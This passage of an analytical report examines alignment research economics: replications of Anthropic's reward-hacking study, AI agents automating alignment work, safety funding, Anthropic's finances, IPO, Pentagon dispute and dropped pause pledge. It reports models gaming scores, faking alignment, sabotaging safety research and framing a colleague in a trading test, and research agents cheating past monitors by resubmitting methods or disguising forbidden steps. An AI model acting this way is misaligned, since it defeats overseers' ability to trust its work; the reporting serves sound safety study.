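Even with access, the researchers were not working with the most capable models. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic had more capable ones. An outsider who studied a strong open model that summer was further behind, but both were studying older models than the ones that worried them most.

Developers can also give outsiders models to practise on. In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open version of that model with its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. A startup can use the open version to test whether its auditing tools catch a known deception, but not to find any hidden objectives in Claude.

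### Changing how a company trains its models

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model games the score instead of doing the task. No outsider could have run the study in the same form. The researchers told a model about certain ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where those cheats worked.

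The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that this happened without any training on the misbehaviour. The model pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. This worried researchers more than the insecure-code experiment because nobody had to choose bad examples. Companies ordinarily train models with imperfect scoring.

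Anthropic found that it could prevent the wider misbehaviour by stopping the cheating or by giving the model more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting, also worked. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used this method to train its commercial models.

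Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to repeat the study without Claude's weights, Anthropic's training tasks or the details of its post-training. They used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters: two from the Olmo 3 family, whose makers publish every stage of training, and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They made some programming-contest problems easy to cheat on, and for one version of the experiment they generated about 70,000 documents describing the cheats.

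Their models cheated readily in most versions, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. When the prompt described the cheats, the worst runs averaged 4.0 to 6.4 percent across six misalignment tests. When the models learned about the cheats from documents, the two runs with the smaller Olmo model reached 12.8 and 10.0 percent, and the two with the larger one reached 6.3 and 5.7 percent. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents.

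Even the highest score rests largely on one test, in which the model plays a trading assistant that can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The model did so 65 percent of the time. Its average is 12.8 percent over all six tests, but 2.4 percent without that one. Misalignment also did not change steadily with model size. The smaller Olmo model was more misaligned when it learned from documents, but the larger one had the highest score when the prompt described the cheats.

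Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with fewer resources. At Redwood Research, a nonprofit, they trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Honest solutions would fail these tests, so the model learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned in the process. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never cheated, whereas Golechha's team had seen no measurable benefit from it.

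Jose and Stastny then trained the model, before it learned to cheat, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. They hoped that it would no longer associate cheating with bad behaviour. The model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on their overall scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Developers who had only asked the model about its views would have thought that the method worked.

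Another team trained GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both models learned to cheat often but showed almost no broader misalignment. In the online discussion of that result, one researcher said that several earlier attempts to produce such misalignment had also failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published record makes the effect look more reliable than it is.

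The experiments differ in the models, the tasks and the way the models learned about cheating, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A startup could have discovered that reward hacking sometimes leads to wider misbehaviour and tested a remedy. But it could not have shown that this happens with the tasks Anthropic uses, and it would have had to persuade Anthropic to adopt the remedy. Only the developer can do both alone. This is probably the best argument for having safety researchers inside a company that trains frontier models, though the company need not be new.

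The replications also show why a lab's claims need outside checking. Government and nonprofit researchers found conditions under which the effect weakened and a remedy failed. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In their smaller experiments, this misalignment became less common but did not go away when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, as it probably does in Anthropic's training.

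### When AI does the research

All of these studies needed people to come up with ideas and run experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave much of that work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, they picked a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and asked the agents to find a way to train the failure out of it.

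Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a method, write it up and train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a specialised AI chip. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

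closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score 20 percent, but one that closed 50 percent on the first and nothing on the second would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

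The agents improved on all ten failures. The leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven failures these people covered, the agents' search overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

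An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960. The people in the study cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for the eight hours spent on one idea. These sums leave out the rented chips, the cost of running the tests and the much larger effort of designing the tests. Even so, a whole automated search costs about as much as one researcher's working day, which any startup could afford.

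In a further experiment closer to the frontier, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65 percent on an alignment audit. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 percent. The comparison favors the agent, because it had been choosing its examples to do well on that same audit. The result is still impressive for so little data, and only a company with access to the unfinished model could have obtained it.

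For failures that researchers can already measure well, this partly turns alignment into a matter of computing budget, because more chips and more agents allow more scored attempts. But the scores depend on the quality of the tests, and when the agents worked on a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise. An automated search could also go wrong without anyone noticing, because it would have recorded as successes the models that passed every standard question but failed on fishing trips. Chen and colleagues guard against this with unseen tests and long simulated conversations, which will catch some hidden failures but cannot cover every context.

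*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research done by AI agents could fail even if the agents don't sabotage it. Many alignment tasks, such as judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a new model is safe, have no clear standard of success. People find it hard to check such work, and the agents may repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. The developer could then end up with a convincing case for safety that contains a serious error. More computing power would produce more of this research without making the error easier to see.

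The agents also cheated sometimes, and the monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, though some agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden step. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but these agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

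Alignment research may become more expensive again as the problems get harder. A half-hour experiment on one chip is enough to study a small model that gives a dishonest answer. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Each experiment would then take far longer, and a rich lab could run many more of them than a startup. For now, automation reduces the advantage of a large staff. It does less to improve access to models, and a startup that rents agents from Anthropic to do its work depends on a competitor.

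### How many people, and what share of the money

Estimates of the number of safety researchers are rough and depend on what counts as safety. One that circulated on AI safety forums in 2026 put the worldwide total at the equivalent of 1,250 full-time researchers in 2025. It used a broad definition of safety, so the number working on alignment must be lower. The same estimate put the combined workforce of the frontier companies at more than 17,000, and the worldwide ratio at no more than one safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers.

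The worldwide estimate of 1,250 people working on safety includes some at universities, nonprofits and government institutes, so dividing it by the 17,000 frontier staff, which gives 7 percent, overstates the share of those staff who work on safety. A company's workforce also includes salespeople and lawyers, so it is a poor measure of how many people work on capability. Olson (2026) looked at how the AI companies are staffed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and thought that everyone focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats roughly 300 to 400 people, so her rough figure is well below the worldwide estimate, as expected, because it covers only company staff.

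The forum estimate puts safety funding from all sources at less than 1 percent of the equity that investors put into frontier companies each year. If the cost of building data centres is included, the ratio is about 1 to 500. Neither figure shows how much of its own budget a frontier lab spends on alignment, which an investor or prospective employee would want to know. Labs rarely commit to a number, though OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power in 2023.

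Safety research made up a higher share of publications, at 3.3 percent of AI papers in 2023. But that figure counts papers of any quality on any kind of safety, and it leaves out research that companies don't publish.

Even with full disclosure, people could disagree about which spending counts as alignment research. Inventing inoculation prompting is alignment research, for example, but using it routinely is part of making the product. A company could double its reported safety spending by counting ordinary post-training as safety work. The number of people who work mainly on alignment and the computing power reserved for them would be harder to inflate.

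### What a slice of one contract would buy

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, quoted by Hindustan Times, says that its computing contracts with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which the company expected in December 2026. That is $37.2 billion a year. SSI's $7 billion would cover the contracts for a little over two months, and $8 billion would cover them for about two and a half.

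Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX into 2029, but that total may not be a firm commitment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month under an earlier version of the deal. Either company could end that agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026). If the larger contracts have the same clause, Anthropic is committed to about three months of payments at a time, or $9.3 billion.

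The table shows what a company could buy for safety research with 1 or 10 percent of the annual $37.2 billion if it spent it all on people or all on chips. A researcher costs $300,000 a year, which is 2,000 hours at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. A chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a price assumed here for illustration.

| Share of the contract | Sum per year | Researchers | Chips running all year | How long $7 billion would last |
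|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $372 million | 1,240 | 14,000 | 19 years |
| 10 percent | $3.72 billion | 12,400 | 142,000 | under 2 years |

One percent of a single contract would thus pay about as many people as the whole field of AI safety was thought to employ in 2025. Ten percent would pay ten times as many, which is far more people than the field has. A company spending that much would have to train newcomers, hire people away from capability research or spend most of the money on chips and automated researchers.

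The real number of people would be smaller, because leading labs pay far more than $150 an hour and researchers need computing power of their own. Resolution, an American organisation founded in 2026 to work on overseeing and automating alignment research, has $160 million and plans to employ 40 to 80 people. If Resolution spent all of that in one year, it would spend $2 million to $4 million per person. At that rate, $372 million would support 93 to 186 people. That is still a large research group, and funding it would cost Anthropic 1 percent of what it pays one supplier.

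The contract is for far more computing power than research needs, because much of the capacity goes to answering customers' requests. Claude can take in up to a million tokens at once, and Hindustan Times points out that doing this for thousands of businesses requires an enormous amount of computing power. A company with no customers doesn't need that capacity, which is why Sutskever says SSI's research budget compares better with its rivals' than its total funding suggests. The alignment studies are small by comparison. Jose and Stastny trained a model on 103 problems, and the Jacobian lens needed 1,000 prompts.

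The contract also understates the cost because SpaceX is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. More importantly, someone has to pay to create a frontier model before anyone can study it. If SSI spent $500 million a year on training, a plausible price for a leading system, and $372 million on alignment research, its $7 billion would last eight years at constant training costs. If training costs doubled every year, the money would run out during the fourth year unless SSI cut its alignment research or fell behind the frontier.

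## Anthropic as a business: who pays for safety

Anthropic plans to pay one supplier $37 billion a year, and charities cannot provide money on that scale. It raised money first from wealthy individuals and venture capitalists, then from the cloud companies that sell it computing power, and increasingly from customers. In November 2026 it also turned to the stock market. Most of these backers could find the deal worthwhile without caring about alignment, so it is important to know what they thought they were paying for.

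### From early backers to cloud companies

Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds research on the risks of AI, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who later went to prison for fraud. According to Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), the company had raised about $11 billion in five rounds by November 2024. Most of that came from Amazon and Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2 billion, and Google added another $1 billion in 2025.

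These investments were partly circular. A cloud company buys shares in a startup, which then spends some of the cash renting the cloud company's chips. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) places Anthropic in a wider group of such deals. Google had just agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million AI chips, under a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. The investments let Anthropic train frontier models before it had the revenue to pay for them. They also benefited the investors, and Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in one quarter of 2025.

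Anthropic depends on companies that compete with it. Amazon and Google resell Claude, and 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms, according to Reuters figures published by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, as CNA reports in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A partner that disliked one of Anthropic's safety decisions would have several ways to make that decision expensive for Anthropic.

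Other investors followed at steeply rising prices. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, nearly three times its valuation that March. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists a $41.3 billion round in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion.

### Customers begin to cover the research

Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $5 billion by August 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts its actual 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

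Anthropic's first prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, allows a rough estimate of its spending. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculates that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year. After paying for that, marketing and its partners' fees, it had about $10.8 billion left, or 66% of its revenue. It spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude.

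Customers were therefore paying for most of the research. The estimate combines alignment with capability research, so it shows that Anthropic can afford alignment research but not how much it does. If, for illustration, a tenth of the $5.93 billion had gone to alignment, that would be about $1.2 billion at an annual rate, more than seven times Resolution's entire $160 million.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, which it attributes mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Of the requirements for affordability,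 Anthropic most clearly meets the need for a renewable source of income.

That income comes from a fairly broad group of companies. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and around 250 of them at least $10 million, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1*. But the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, with none supplying more than a tenth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The New Republic reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth, which is compatible with the other figures if each supplies nearly a tenth. Many customers have no long-term contract and could leave whenever a rival's model suited them better.

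### Why the reported loss was so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Accounting rules require the company to record that rise as a loss, even though it spent no cash.

Suppose a startup worth $10 billion borrows $100 million from an investor, who can swap the loan for 1 percent of the company, also worth $100 million. If the company's value rises to $50 billion, that stake is worth $500 million, and the startup records a $400 million loss even though it has paid out no cash. The existing shareholders still bear a cost, because they will have to share a more valuable company with the investor.

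Revaluations of this kind accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. The annual charge had grown with the company's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The operating loss for the half-year, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

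The bills for computing power are a more serious burden, but press reports of their size range from about $475 billion to $895 billion. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so journalists had to add up the individual contracts, which differ in how firmly they bind the company. Tom's Hardware gives these amounts and terms:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
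| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a breach or a failure to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
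| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | In part |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | Only after a breach, but the contract fixes no sum |
| Google and others, chips for 2028–2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |

The first five rows add up to $475.2 billion. The Wall Street Journal almost certainly added these rows to get the $475 billion that The New Republic quotes, since they are the contracts with stated sums that Anthropic can hardly escape. All nine rows come to between $782 billion and $807 billion. That higher total gives the SpaceX deal, which Anthropic can soon leave, the same weight as the more binding Amazon deal.

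Reuters had reported a total of $518 billion in September, based on an earlier, confidential draft. The six contracts in that draft add up to that amount, and about 80 percent of it was in the four that Anthropic could not normally cancel. By late October, Anthropic had enlarged three of the six and signed with Nscale and Lambda.

Anthropic supplied the missing total on 2 November, giving its own figure of $895.4 billion. This covers purchases and leases signed before and after 30 September, including some that the October filing did not describe. The payments run until 2045.

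Anthropic has $69.8 billion in payments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales in November brought in about $105 billion more. Together, these could cover payments at that rate for more than three years without any revenue, if Anthropic had no other costs.

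But the payments will rise. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's pace, so the company has to keep growing to pay for capacity it has already ordered.

One contract makes slow growth more expensive. Anthropic may pay Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A long delay to a model for safety reasons could trigger the higher rate if it reduced Anthropic's sales enough. The company has enough cash to survive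 the delay, but it would have to explain the cost to its shareholders.

### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic describes a fairly ordinary way of winning corporate customers. In the passages of the prospectus that The New Republic quotes, people try Claude, find it useful and persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic also tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which would be a disadvantage at least in the short run. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

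The rival explanation is that customers came because Claude was good at writing code. Hindustan Times attributes much of the revenue growth to businesses that use Claude for software and office work, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a key driver. Claude Code had a run rate of $500 million in August 2025, about three months after its general release. One customer, Ron Nachum of the startup Sapien, said then that he had moved most of his company's AI spending to Anthropic from OpenAI and Google, citing speed and skill at generating code, as 王 reports in *Anthropic完成130億美元融資 估值近三倍跳至1830億美元*. He is only one customer, but safety played no obvious part in the decision he described.

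The third quarter of 2026 is a better test of whether customers choose Anthropic mainly for safety. Its revenue grew by 47 percent that quarter, after growing by 144 percent in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. If safety were the main attraction, that decline should have mattered less to customers. But the slowdown may have other causes. Anthropic has often lacked the computing power to serve its existing customers, and some observers think companies use less AI in summer.

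Good independent evidence on buyers' motives is scarce. Bain, a consultancy, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) connects this with corporate buyers' growing alarm about their AI spending, including on Claude. The survey did not measure how much buyers value safety, but a company that already finds AI too expensive is unlikely to pay extra for alignment. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that also surveys corporate AI buyers, is an investor in Anthropic, so its findings about Anthropic's popularity need independent confirmation.

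A more useful survey would ask buyers to choose between models that differ in price, coding ability and a specific safety property. The property should be specific because customers may well value some kinds of safety more than others. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots, and Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help users plan violent attacks. A business that offers a chatbot to the public has an obvious interest in such refusals. A programming tool that can change a company's code also has to be dependable, so some of what buyers call coding ability is reliability. Buyers have less reason to pay for safety research on future models.

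It seems most likely that customers pay for useful software and Anthropic spends part of the income on safety research they did not ask for, much as newspapers once used classified advertisements to pay for foreign correspondents. This subsidy can support a lot of good work, but it depends on the business staying profitable and on managers continuing to want the research, because few customers would notice if it stopped.

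### The Pentagon objects to Anthropic's limits

One large customer, the Pentagon, objected to Anthropic's principles. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Press Rundown reports in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, using a power that officials had mostly used against hostile or compromised suppliers.

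The Pentagon based its designations on two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations was unlawful. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no reasonable basis to think it would sabotage its own model. But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

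The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block something the military considered necessary and covered by its contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) covers both cases).

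This result is awkward for alignment as a selling point, because Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted different things from the same model. Making Claude follow Anthropic's limits more reliably also made the Pentagon less able to count on it to follow orders.

The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other parts of the federal government can still buy it. After the decision, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

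The $200 million contract was small by then, since Anthropic earns that much in little more than a day at the third quarter's pace. The restrictions on contractors could cost more, because a company that works for the Pentagon may find it simpler to avoid Claude than to prove which projects involve it. Still, the refusal is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss to keep a promise. Anthropic could not have known in February how far the government would go, and its revenue was much smaller then. But the dispute was about how customers may use a model, so it doesn't show much about whether Anthropic would accept a similar loss for alignment research.

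The case may also discourage other companies from following Anthropic's example, because the race to the top depends on rivals seeing a careful company rewarded, and here they saw the government punish one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the court's broad reading of the law could be used against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

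In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns of political resistance to new data centres in the United States, where it has most of its capacity, as Business Standard reports in *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance*. Any company building on this scale would face that problem, which has little to do with Anthropic's safety brand. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Some of the hostility concerns safety, and it comes from the opposite side to the Pentagon's. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

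### What the stock market bought

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had priced its shares at $83 the night before, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors, and they opened at $111.50. They were up about 35 percent early in the session, but the gain later shrank to around 18 percent. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Alphabet, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. All five supply it with chips or computing power, so the circular financing of its early years continued on a larger scale.

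At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect much more growth.

Anthropic told investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its purpose is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The public also bought shares that can never outvote the founders. In June, analysts at PitchBook (2026) had treated the company's governance as a factor in the investment. They scored it 8.0 and expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus revealed who would control the company.

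By the day of the listing, most published comment was about money. Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the shares at $92. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026), the risks its analyst mentioned were slower growth, the cost of developing and running the models, and competition. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), expected the company to capture a large share of the industry's profits. The day before the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless, but the shares opened far above the offer price.

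Investors may have accepted the high price because they think a careful company will do better in the long run, or because they doubt that the mission will cost them much. The prospectus gave them some reason for the second view. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also finds the prospectus quite open about the business plan, which is to use AI to build better AI, and about the danger of losing to rivals if that fails.

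Amodei was firmer on the day of the listing. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times). He did not make the promise conditional on what rivals do. If keeping it ever requires Anthropic to slow down alone, that will go against what shareholders who relied on the prospectus expected.

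## Anthropic's safety record: research published and promises changed

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over each model. Anthropic has made public safety promises since 2023 and has a mixed record of keeping them. It publishes extensively on the dangers of its own models, including findings that embarrass it, but it has withdrawn its best-known safety commitment.

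### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and outsiders have tried to replicate some of it, including the study of reward hacking. In March 2026 alone, it posted a method for finding the kinds of request that reliably make a model act out of character, an AI agent for automating safety fine-tuning, and a measure of how easily test conversations can be told from real ones. That measure could help every developer whose models recognise tests.

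Anthropic also publishes system cards for its models and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the harm they could do. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", even though it was three months from selling shares.

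The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats a different passage as more serious. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on its contractors' chats. The gap concerned misuse rather than alignment, but a customer who tested Claude would not have found it, which shows how much outsiders depend on Anthropic to report its own mistakes.

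### How far outsiders can check it

People used to disagree about whether anyone could properly audit a frontier lab. On forums where safety researchers discuss company policies, an Anthropic employee argued that no outside body could yet do so. A member of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, thought that labs' unwillingness to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise.

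Access has improved since then. When METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence it could not publish, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust. Anthropic also lets government institutes in Britain and the United States test its models.

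These arrangements are better than a company's own assurances, but Anthropic chose to enter into them and can decide how far they go. Anthropic partly meets the standard for outside checking. Researchers can repeat some of its experiments and METR can challenge its reasoning, but nobody outside can routinely confirm what happens during training. Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators was an attempt to change that.

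### What rivals copied

If the race to the top works, other developers should be using Anthropic's ideas. Anthropic published Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles, so rivals are free to use it. Publication does not show that they do, and the clearest evidence that rivals have copied Anthropic is about company practices.

The best example is still Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Altman named the practice and said "we will do the same" within a day of Anthropic's announcement.

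For scaling policies, the evidence is the number of companies that have one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compares nine developers in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not. Anthropic went first, but new laws in Europe and several American states were also pushing companies to write them. The institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

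### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, Anthropic said it would keep building more capable models but would pause if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. The pledge applied regardless of what anyone else did. It was a good example of a company limiting its own choices, because outsiders could see in advance what Anthropic had agreed to do and could embarrass it if it broke the pledge.

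Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the fixed rule with regular Risk Reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Missing one of these goals would embarrass Anthropic but would not by itself stop a training run.

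Suppose a new model turns out to be dangerous and the safeguards will take three more months. Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic would have waited for them. Under version 3.0, it would wait only if its lead were large enough, so a rival one month behind could be a reason to continue. The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts this, because in it a leader's precautions depend on its lead.

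Anthropic argues in its defence that stopping alone might not make anyone safer. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. The company now distinguishes between what it can do by itself, such as choosing safety over speed when a particular decision brings them into conflict, and slowing the whole field, which it thinks requires governments and rivals to act together under verifiable rules.

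This argument has some merit, because if a careful lab pauses and a careless one overtakes it, the careful lab loses its influence when it matters most. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to be careful is valuable mainly when others are close behind. A condition about having a significant lead also gives the company a lot of discretion, because it has to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

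Anthropic also gave up the pledge at a bad time, just as its models were getting close to the dangers the pledge was meant to address. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning in February. In April, it withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. This does not prove that the old pledge would have stopped Mythos.

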